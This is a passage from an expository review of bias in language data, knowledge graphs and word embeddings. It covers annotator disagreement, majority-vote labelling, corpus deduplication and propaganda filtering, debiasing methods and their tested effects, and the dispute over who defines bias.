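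Party seems to matter more when the text comes from a politician. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) describes an experiment in which Republican voters rated statements by Republican politicians as more truthful than Democratic voters did, whether expert fact-checkers considered the statements true or false. Democratic voters similarly favored statements by Democratic politicians.

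Language and place also affect judgements. *POLAR* (2025), a collection of polarising posts in many languages, used the same guidelines for every language, but agreement varied between languages, and some terms had no direct equivalent. While preparing test sentences for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), annotators from two Indonesian cities disagreed about the ordinary word "dan" ("and"), which seemed too formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated language models' answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. The 50 most disputed answers each received both a 1 and a 5, so a shared native language doesn't guarantee even rough agreement.

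Members of a group targeted by a slur can disagree about whether a post containing it is hate speech. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs that some of their targets have reclaimed. Members of each targeted group read 100 posts and decided, among other things, whether they would report each one as hate speech. Agreement was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.15 for a slur against gay people, 0.06 for one against Black people and 0.21 for one against women. Telling the annotators to assume that the writer belonged to the group hardly improved agreement. In interviews, they explained their judgements partly by their own experiences with the words.

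The study had only six to nine untrained annotators per slur, recruited through networks for people in AI, so its figures are weak evidence about the groups as a whole. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the posts often lacked the context needed to tell a joke between friends from an insult. Still, the results are a problem for developers who hope that a few members of a group can supply the correct label.

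### Whose judgement becomes the label

Most developers settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined what this hides in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about 48.7 per cent of the training posts.

Carelessness can't easily explain all of this disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that some workers called hateful and others merely offensive, and compared the words the workers had highlighted as reasons for their labels. In 58 per cent of the pairs of workers who chose different labels, at least half of the highlighted words were the same, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These workers had apparently noticed the same language but set different thresholds for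 hate. Some of the split votes may still be mistakes, since three votes are too few to rule that out.

A classifier trained on the majority labels matched the majority on 80 per cent of the unanimous posts and 58 per cent of the disputed ones, a difference not visible in its overall accuracy of 69 per cent. It was also overconfident, assigning an average probability of 71 per cent to its wrong answers about posts on the border between hateful and offensive.

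Training on the split of votes barely changed the accuracy. A model with a separate output for each of 106 workers was less confident when it was wrong, at 50 per cent, but did slightly worse on disputed posts. However, all these tests counted the majority's answer as correct, so a model got no credit for accurately predicting a minority view.

The choice of judges can greatly change how accurate a tool appears. In an invented example, everyone agrees about 60 of 100 political terms, but camp A considers the other 40 loaded and camp B considers them neutral. Two tools label the 60 agreed terms correctly, but only one flags the other 40.

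| Panel | Tool that flags the 40 terms | Tool that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges from camp A, one from camp B | 100% | 60% |
| One judge from camp A, two from camp B | 60% | 100% |

Replacing one judge reverses the ranking. Both accuracy figures are correct, but a user who sees only "100 per cent accurate" can't tell that the tool's labels match one camp's view on every disputed term.

A developer could look for a neutral standard outside the panel, such as the legal name of a tax or law. This works for "estate tax", but legislators also choose names to win support. The developer could instead call a term neutral only if judges from both camps accept it, and label the rest "disputed". That would describe the 40 terms more accurately, but a camp could make any word disputed by objecting to it. The developer would also have to decide which camps count. Reviewers who decide which of WordNet's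 categories for people are offensive have much the same problem.

Demartini and colleagues argue that correcting biased labels introduces the corrector's own bias. They would prefer to record who supplied each label and show this to users. When people disagree about whether a word is loaded, this seems better than a single accuracy figure, because users could at least see whose judgement they were getting.

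### Words on which nearly everyone agrees

Even so, people agree on many labels. Just over half of the training posts in HateXplain got the same label from all three workers. Yano and colleagues chose many of their sentences because they contained partisan phrases or emotional words, yet 55 per cent of the judgements were "no bias", and many of these were unanimous. If a labelling tool flags a word that judges from both political camps consider neutral, political disagreement doesn't explain the error.

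People also agree about much of the most hostile language. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed fictional social media posts modelled on real cases to 2,622 Germans and Americans. Their judgements depended mainly on the type and severity of the message, and less on the context.

In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested whether Democrats would mainly want to censor attacks on marginalised groups and Republicans attacks on white people. The two parties largely agreed about the hate speech that platforms should censor, but mistakenly believed that they disagreed. Some complaints about a partisan labeller may therefore rest on a false idea of what the other side wants. These two studies dealt with hate speech, though, so they don't show whether the parties also agree about political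 terms such as "death tax".

Democrats and Republicans are further apart on false news. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Democrats had a 69 per cent probability of wanting a false headline removed, compared with 34 per cent for Republicans. The probability of regarding the removal as censorship was 29 per cent for Democrats and 65 per cent for Republicans. Both parties judged the same headlines, so whether people regard a removal as censorship depends partly on their party.

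## Tests of ways to reduce the bias

Developers can try to remove bias from the corpus, the software that extracts statements from it, the finished graph, the embeddings or the application. Researchers have tested some of these remedies and only proposed others. The tests mostly concern gender, and sometimes nationality or religion, but not partisan terms such as "death tax", so they are indirect evidence about political labels.

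### Removing copies from the corpus

Copied text inflates counts, so an obvious first step is to delete the copies. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a language model that covers 34 European languages. Tilde's software deleted identical lines, then compared paragraphs by their five-word sequences. A paragraph counted as a copy if more than half of its sequences had already occurred, and a document counted as a copy if more than half of its paragraphs were copies.

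This method catches a long press release even if an editor has changed a few words, but it can miss a short slogan. A 60-word paragraph has 56 five-word sequences, and changing one word alters at most five of them. A 12-word slogan has only eight, so changing a word in the middle can leave just three intact, which is below the threshold.

The team checked how much text the finished model had memorised. They gave it the first half of each of 965 training documents and compared its continuations with the second half. Most continuations were clearly different from the originals. One exception was a long Estonian medical text, which had appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice in the translation data. In an English and a French document, the model reproduced standard page headers. These documents came from a collection that the team had not deduplicated as a whole, so copies could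 survive cleaning and still affect the model.

The check measured copying and did not test for bias. To find out whether removing duplicates changes political answers, the team would have had to train another model with the duplicates left in, and training the first model took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

Deleting duplicates can also remove independent evidence. Many people would independently write "cats are animals" in exactly those words. If software counts the sentence only once, it gives it no more weight than a bizarre claim that one person made on one page. Whether sentences share an origin therefore matters more than whether they are identical, and the software can judge their origin only if it records sources.

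### Balancing sources and filtering propaganda

Tilde also tried to balance the languages in its corpus by repeating text in the smaller ones up to about two and a half times. This raised Latvian, for example, from 9.8 billion to 22.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The repetition helps the model write good Latvian but doesn't balance opinions, because repeating all the Latvian text leaves each opinion's share of it unchanged. To balance opinions, a developer would first have to sort documents by political camp and decide the right ratio.

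The team did filter the Russian documents for political content. They first removed websites on public and custom blacklists, including outlets that the European Union has banned. The remaining text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they sorted the documents statistically into 200 clusters by vocabulary. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which held about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. As far as they know, nobody had done this for a language model before.

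Bergmanis and colleagues defend the filter by citing Russian censorship. Under a law of March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine face up to 15 years in prison. Russian pages on the war therefore mostly express the state's view, which the team attributes to suppression rather than public agreement. They also cite investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently mainly to get them into AI training data. An audit found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false stories about a third of the time.

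Critics can object that this replaces one selection of texts with another. The filter deletes texts by subject rather than accuracy, so an exile's essay against the war could fall into the same cluster as a state broadcast in favour of it. The team admits that strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from discussion forums. They did not filter other languages because they think those languages come from countries where people can express different views. But the corpus also includes Turkish, and Yang and Roberts list Turkey among the governments that have censored Wikipedia.

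Bergmanis and colleagues say they were legally required to remove banned outlets, but they chose to add the topic filter. Their reasons are good, and they published the rule, so others can dispute it. However, they didn't train an unfiltered version for comparison, and they didn't evaluate political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for most of the 34 languages. The filter may have made the model less partisan, or it may only have left it with less Russian text on these subjects. Having less text matters because a name that hardly occurs can get an almost arbitrary score, as the denounced dissidents in Baidu Baike show.

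### Changing what the extraction software learns from

*Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Neural Relation Extraction* (Gaut, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested three remedies on software that predicts whether a sentence links a person to a spouse, occupation, birth date or birthplace. Its dataset contained about 45,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles about men and women. Without any remedy, the software recognised marriages more reliably in articles about men than in articles about women.

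The training data had 27,048 sentences from articles about men and 9,391 from articles about women. The team tried downsampling, discarding sentences from the articles about men until the two numbers were about equal. They also tried debiased word embeddings, from which an algorithm had removed a gender direction.

Their third remedy was data augmentation, which adds a gender-swapped copy of every sentence. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example "Mary likes her mother Jan". The software replaces the names with codes and swaps the gendered words to produce "E1 likes his father E2". The developer then trains the software on both versions.

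Gaut and colleagues measured overall performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true links the software finds, and has a maximum of 1. They measured bias as the gap between the F1 scores for men and women, averaged over the four types of link.

| Remedy | F1 score | Average gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.016 |
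| Downsampling | 0.860 | 0.010 |
| Debiased embeddings | 0.902 | 0.016 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 0.866 | 0.026 |
| Downsampling and debiased embeddings | 0.872 | 0.009 |

Downsampling was the only one of the three remedies that reduced the gap by itself, but it also lowered the F1 score slightly, by 0.026. Kraft and Usbeck nevertheless describe it as the only one that reduced bias without a loss of performance. The lower F1 score may come from having less text, since downsampling discarded almost half of the training sentences. Gaut and colleagues also calculated a combined score by subtracting the gap from the F1 score, and downsampling scored 0.851, worse than the 0.870 with no remedy.

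Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences widened the gap, which the team suspects is because the artificial sentences contain new patterns that mislead the software. Downsampling cut the gap almost to zero for every link except occupation. That exception matters for concept graphs because, of the four links, occupation ("she is an engineer") is the closest to an is-a statement.

Downsampling would also do little for a graph that software builds by counting. If 30 per cent of a group's extracted is-a statements are insults and a developer keeps a random half of the sentences about that group, about 30 per cent of the remaining statements will still be insults, so the typicality scores will hardly change. To lower that share, the developer would have to discard hostile sentences in particular, which would require a rule for what counts as hostile.

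### Removing entries from a finished graph

Such a rule is easier to apply to a graph, where each entry is a short statement. Mehrabi and colleagues ran ConceptNet's links through their two programs for sentiment and regard, kept only the links that both programs marked as neutral, and retrained the COMeT model on those. Before the retraining, COMeT's output was much less neutral than ConceptNet itself.

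The share of neutral statements barely rose on the automatic measures, from 62.6 to 63.2 per cent by sentiment and from 78.2 to 78.6 per cent by regard. Crowd workers rated 3,000 statements from the two versions, and the share they judged neutral rose more, from 55.8 to 60.5 per cent. But they also rated the filtered model's statements as less valid, and its quality score fell from 55.8 to 49.9, slightly more than the gain in neutrality.

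The filter could not remove what COMeT had learned before the developers trained it on ConceptNet. It also deleted praise as well as insults, and probably many harmless links, such as the one between "barking mad" and "British". A filter that removed only prejudice might have fewer drawbacks, but the programs aren't accurate enough to make that possible.

ConceptNet's developers have mostly used rules to remove harmful entries. According to the notes for version 5.5.5, they filtered out harmful statements from "disruptive or confused" volunteers. They had removed some of these before, but the statements came back because the old filters no longer matched them after a change in how the graph stored its terms. The developers could prevent this by automatically searching each new release for entries they had already removed.

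The opposite approach is to add entries. Kraft and Usbeck describe a test in which researchers added women to samples of Wikidata and DBpedia until the five most common occupations had equal numbers of men and women. Software trained on the new data predicted more women, but the gap between the proportion of women in the predictions and in the data grew. The method also depends on having real people to add, and Wikidata has no female American presidents, for example. In another test, researchers added invented women to occupations with more men than women, and the effect on bias varied by occupation. Removing the entries that contributed most to a bias worked better than removing entries at random.

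### The review of WordNet's categories for people

The largest review of is-a categories came from computer vision. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million images sorted into 21,841 categories from WordNet. In 2009, its developers had tried to remove offensive categories by deleting any whose WordNet definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This missed many, because WordNet didn't always mark them as offensive.

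For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), 12 graduate students from four countries reviewed all 2,832 categories for people. They marked a category as unsafe if it was offensive, such as a slur, or sensitive, such as a sexual orientation or a religion.

| Result of the review | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Provisionally safe | 1,239 | 577,244 |

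The students judged 56 per cent of the categories unsafe. Their criteria were broad because ImageNet attaches labels to photographs of strangers, and guessing someone's religion from a photograph is objectionable even if the name of the religion is polite. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many of WordNet's words for people are insults. The team also found that only 158 of the 1,239 remaining categories could be recognised from an image, which can't show that a person is a philanthropist, for example.

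A concept graph for text needs different criteria. If its editors removed religions and sexual orientations, software could no longer work out that a Methodist is a Christian, and articles about gay people might become harder to find. It would be better to keep neutral names for groups and remove slurs, which requires judging each word.

Yang and colleagues call offensiveness subjective and changeable, and describe the safe categories as only temporarily safe. They also cite research in which people's ratings of swear words depended heavily on the surrounding dialogue. Their reviewers saw categories without any dialogue, so they had to reject any word that might cause offence in some contexts. The counts show how much such a panel would remove, but not whether another panel would have made the same choices or how software behaves after the removal.

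### Subtracting a direction from an embedding

An embedding has no entries to delete, but a developer can change its numbers. The best-known method is hard debiasing, which researchers introduced in 2016. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, explain it before testing it. The developer first finds a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", by subtracting one word's list of numbers from the other's. The published version combines ten pairs. If g is this direction, scaled to length 1, the gender bias of a word w is the product w · g, and the corrected word is

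w′ = w − (w · g) × g

The developer does this for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen".

In an invented example with three numbers per word, "he" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "she" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Their difference is (1.2, 0, 0), which scales to g = (1, 0, 0). The product w · g is then the word's first number, which the correction sets to zero.

| Word | Before | w · g | After |
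|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.60, 0, 0.80) | −0.60 | (0, 0, 0.80) |
| receptionist | (−0.48, 0.36, 0.80) | −0.48 | (0, 0.36, 0.80) |
| engineer | (0.48, 0.36, −0.80) | 0.48 | (0, 0.36, −0.80) |

"Nurse", "receptionist" and "engineer" are now each as similar to "he" as to "she", so the bias is gone by the method's own definition. But the cosine similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" has only fallen from 0.93 to 0.91, and between "nurse" and "engineer" it has only risen from −0.93 to −0.91. The jobs stereotyped as female are still close together and far from "engineer", so a classifier could easily separate them from it.

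Gonen and Goldberg found the same thing in real embeddings. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original measure, leaving out words gendered by definition, and had software sort them into two clusters after debiasing. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias in 92.5 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

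They then tested a method designed to concentrate gender information in one number of each word's embedding during training, so that developers can drop that number afterwards. The classifier did even better on these embeddings, labelling 96.5 per cent of the words correctly. Both experiments used strongly biased words, so the results would probably be weaker for typical ones. Even so, a labeller trained on a few examples could pick up much of the old stereotype from a word's neighbours.

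Hard debiasing has practical advantages. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* lists it as a method that doesn't require retraining the model, unlike data augmentation. Hard debiasing didn't hurt performance on standard tests of word similarity. In the experiment by Gaut and colleagues, the software did slightly better with debiased embeddings, but the gap between men and women stayed the same.

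Researchers have adapted the method for graph embeddings. According to Kraft and Usbeck, it removed the measured link between gender and occupation, but stronger corrections reduced accuracy more. A more promising technique trains one part of the software to hide a person's gender and another to guess it, until the guesses are little better than chance. In one test, a separate classifier could still predict occupations as accurately as before. But a similar attempt by another team did not fully remove the bias, probably because related facts about a person still revealed the hidden fact.

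The method would be harder to apply to politics. "He" and "she" differ mainly in gender, and English has many such pairs. "Death tax" and "estate tax" are a comparable pair, but few political terms have such a close counterpart. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" name opposing positions, so subtracting the difference between them would remove some of their meaning along with any favorable connotations.

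### ConceptNet Numberbatch

Speer, Chin and colleagues state in *ConceptNet Numberbatch* that every version of ConceptNet's embeddings since 17.04 has included a step to counteract stereotypes. Luminoso, the company behind the embeddings, says that one aim is to correct for pornography, which is heavily overrepresented on the web. Ordinary words that describe people can pick up sexual associations from it, and these could then appear in a client's analysis of customer reviews.

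Numberbatch did well in the tests by Speer and by Sweeney and Najafian, but neither test isolated the effect of the debiasing step. The good results also don't extend to every use. Kraft and Usbeck report that when researchers used ConceptNet's embeddings to recognise people's names, the accuracy varied strongly between names associated with different ethnicities and genders.

The developers make modest claims for the method. Luminoso calls the word "de-biasing" somewhat overpromising, because no algorithm can turn flawed human text into objective truth. Prejudice can also enter later, such as through the examples a developer uses to train a classifier. In the notes for a 2019 release, ConceptNet's developers agree that debiasing by algorithm is insufficient, but argue that this is no reason to skip it. That is reasonable as long as users don't treat the debiased embeddings as proof that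 their own product is fair.

### Counting and weighting sources

Software could also use provenance to count how many independent sources support a statement, rather than how many sentences do. In the Harbour Plan example, this would undo the effect of copying one "extremist idea" sentence 100 times but keep the evidence from people who independently wrote "cats are animals".

It is hard to decide which sources are independent. The Pravda network had more than 190 websites when a French government agency exposed it in 2024. If every site called a politician an extremist, software that counts websites would find more than 190 sources for the claim. Counting owners instead would reduce these to one, but someone would first have to discover who owns the sites. A developer could group sites that often publish the same text, although that might also merge honest newspapers that print the same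 news agency reports.

Software could also give some documents more weight than others. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, tested a version of this on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. The method estimated how much the embedding's bias score would change if each article were left out of the corpus. It then gave less weight to articles that raised the score and more to those that lowered it, without deleting any.

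| Association | Effect size before | Effect size after |
|---|---|---|
| Science with men, arts with women | 0.577 | 0.461 |
| Instruments with pleasantness, weapons with unpleasantness | 1.04 | 0.964 |

The method recalculates only the words used in the bias test, at most 100 out of a vocabulary of 44,806, so it could hardly have changed the embedding's score on a set of word analogies. The score stayed at about 35 per cent, which McGovern takes as an encouraging sign that the method affects only the offending words. The lower effect sizes come from the same recalculated words, so they don't show that related words improved. McGovern acknowledges that developers would have to repeat the procedure for every kind of bias they wanted to reduce.

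McGovern compares the method to how historians judge a source's reliability, but the method doesn't measure an article's accuracy. It could give less weight to a truthful biography of a female poet, because the biography connects women with the arts, and more weight to an invented story about a female physicist. To weight political articles by accuracy, a developer would need a separate rating for each source. Choosing the raters would then raise the same questions as choosing the annotators.

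A third possibility is for the graph to record who makes each claim. It could store "the *Daily Example* calls land reformers extremists" (the newspaper is invented) instead of "a land reformer is an extremist". The attributed version stays true even if the newspaper is wrong. A labeller could then count how many sources use the description and check whether they all belong to one camp.

This proposal fits the evidence that software has, since a sentence shows only what somebody wrote. It would work badly for quotations unless the software could tell a newspaper's own words from those of a politician it quotes. It would also make the graph larger and slower to use, and a developer would still have to decide how many sources a statement needs before it is safe to treat as fact. It was not tried in any of the tests above.

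### Changes in the application

An application can limit the harm from a biased graph. The simplest proposal is to show the evidence for a flag. When the tool marks "Harbour Plan" as loaded, it could also list the categories it found, their counts and a few of the original sentences. Users might then notice that 100 of the sentences are copies. This requires a graph that records its sources.

An application could also abstain when its sources disagree. For example, it could flag a term if at least 80 per cent of independent sources use a loaded description, call it neutral if at most 20 per cent do, and otherwise show "disputed". Suppose a term has ten sources and one uses the loaded description, so the term is neutral. With a single threshold of 50 per cent, a campaign would need eight new websites using that description to get the term flagged. With the 80 per cent threshold, it would need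 35, but two would be enough to have the term falsely marked as disputed.

Appeals would let users correct mistakes that the developers missed. Yang and colleagues planned a form on the ImageNet website where users could report more categories as unsafe. They don't describe a way to ask for a category to be restored, and a blocklist will tend to grow if users can only ask for additions. Kraft and Usbeck recommend that developers publish contact details for complaints, along with a description of the data, its known limitations and the people who supplied or labelled it.

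All three are proposals, with little evidence on how well they would work in a word labeller. Researchers could test them fairly cheaply by showing users the same flags with and without the evidence and counting how many wrong flags they notice. They could test appeals by comparing how often complaints from each political camp succeed.

### The dispute over who decides

Every remedy needs a definition of bias, and people disagree about who should supply it. Janowicz, Yan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small experiment in *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*. They took all the popes, American five-star generals and American presidents in DBpedia, a graph based on Wikipedia, and recorded that each was male. They then ran software that looks for general rules, and it learned with high confidence that popes, five-star generals and presidents are male.

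All three rules fit the data perfectly, but for different reasons. Popes are male by definition. The rank of five-star general is no longer in use, so the list of holders is closed. The rule about presidents only describes the past. The software cannot tell these cases apart using the data, so a person has to decide which rule to suppress.

Janowicz and colleagues conclude that debiasing isn't neutral, because it depends on social norms that may differ between countries. They worry that the same methods could be used for censorship and manipulation. A program that deletes hostile descriptions of a minority could be made to delete hostile descriptions of a government by changing only its list of protected terms.

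Yang and Roberts ask what an unbiased attitude towards democracy or surveillance would look like, and how anyone would test for it. This problem is harder than gender bias, where a developer can at least aim to treat men and women alike. Placing "democracy" exactly halfway between "stability" and "chaos" in an embedding would also be a political claim, and plenty of people would reject it.

The only standard Yang and Roberts can suggest applies to the text rather than the result. Under this standard, a corpus is unbiased if nobody has excluded certain ideas from it in advance. This suits the case of censorship well, because nobody has to decide how favourable a description of democracy should be. But they admit that identifying the missing views and restoring them afterwards is difficult. The standard also doesn't help when a corpus contains all views but one is much more common.

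People can share this standard and still disagree about the remedy, as with Tilde's Russian filter. Bergmanis and colleagues justify the filter by pointing to the suppression of other views, which also concerns Yang and Roberts. However, the filter removes the dominant view without restoring the missing ones. Defenders can reply that the model still gets other views from its other languages and that leaving the propaganda in would also have been a choice, while critics can object that a Latvian company has decided what Russian speakers' text may contribute on war and history. Adding Russian text from exiles and independent media would answer both sides better, if there is enough of it.

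Another response is to avoid having a single decision-maker. Janowicz and colleagues see having many separately built graphs as a strength. For example, three collections of place data each have a category for theatres. One is meant to list every existing theatre, another those of cultural or historical interest, and the third those that matter for works of art. A user who compares them can see that each reflects a choice, but a single merged graph would hide this. Yang and colleagues similarly planned to let ImageNet's users choose the mix of ages, genders and skin colours in a set of images, instead of fixing one mix for everybody.

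This protects users from one editor's politics, but it leaves the decision to each application's developer. Someone whose post a platform has flagged gains little if it would have passed under a different graph. When a tool can delete or hide text, the people affected need to know which definition the operator chose and how to challenge it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Developers need to find out why a word was flagged before they try to correct the flag, because a remedy for the wrong cause can fail or even make the problem worse. For example, replacing the annotators won't restore sentences that a censor deleted, and a word on a blocklist will stay there after the corpus is rebalanced.

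| Cause of the flag | Remedy that addresses it | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies of one text | Delete copies, or count independent sources | Tilde tested its model for memorised text, but not for bias; counting sources is a proposal |
| Skewed but uncensored text | Rebalance or reweight the text, filter the graph, or correct the embeddings | Tested, with mostly small gains, often some loss of accuracy, and bias that remains recoverable |
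| Censored text | Add text from outside the censor's reach | Labels changed when researchers swapped encyclopedias, but they didn't test this as a remedy |
| State propaganda in the text | Filter the sources, or add independent ones | Tilde filtered its corpus but did not test the effect on bias |
| Annotators' views or instructions | Record who gave each label, publish the instructions and show disagreements | Mostly proposals; training on split votes barely changed accuracy |
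| A written rule | Publish the rule, recheck it at each release and allow appeals in both directions | Proposals, although ConceptNet's failed filters show the need for rechecking |
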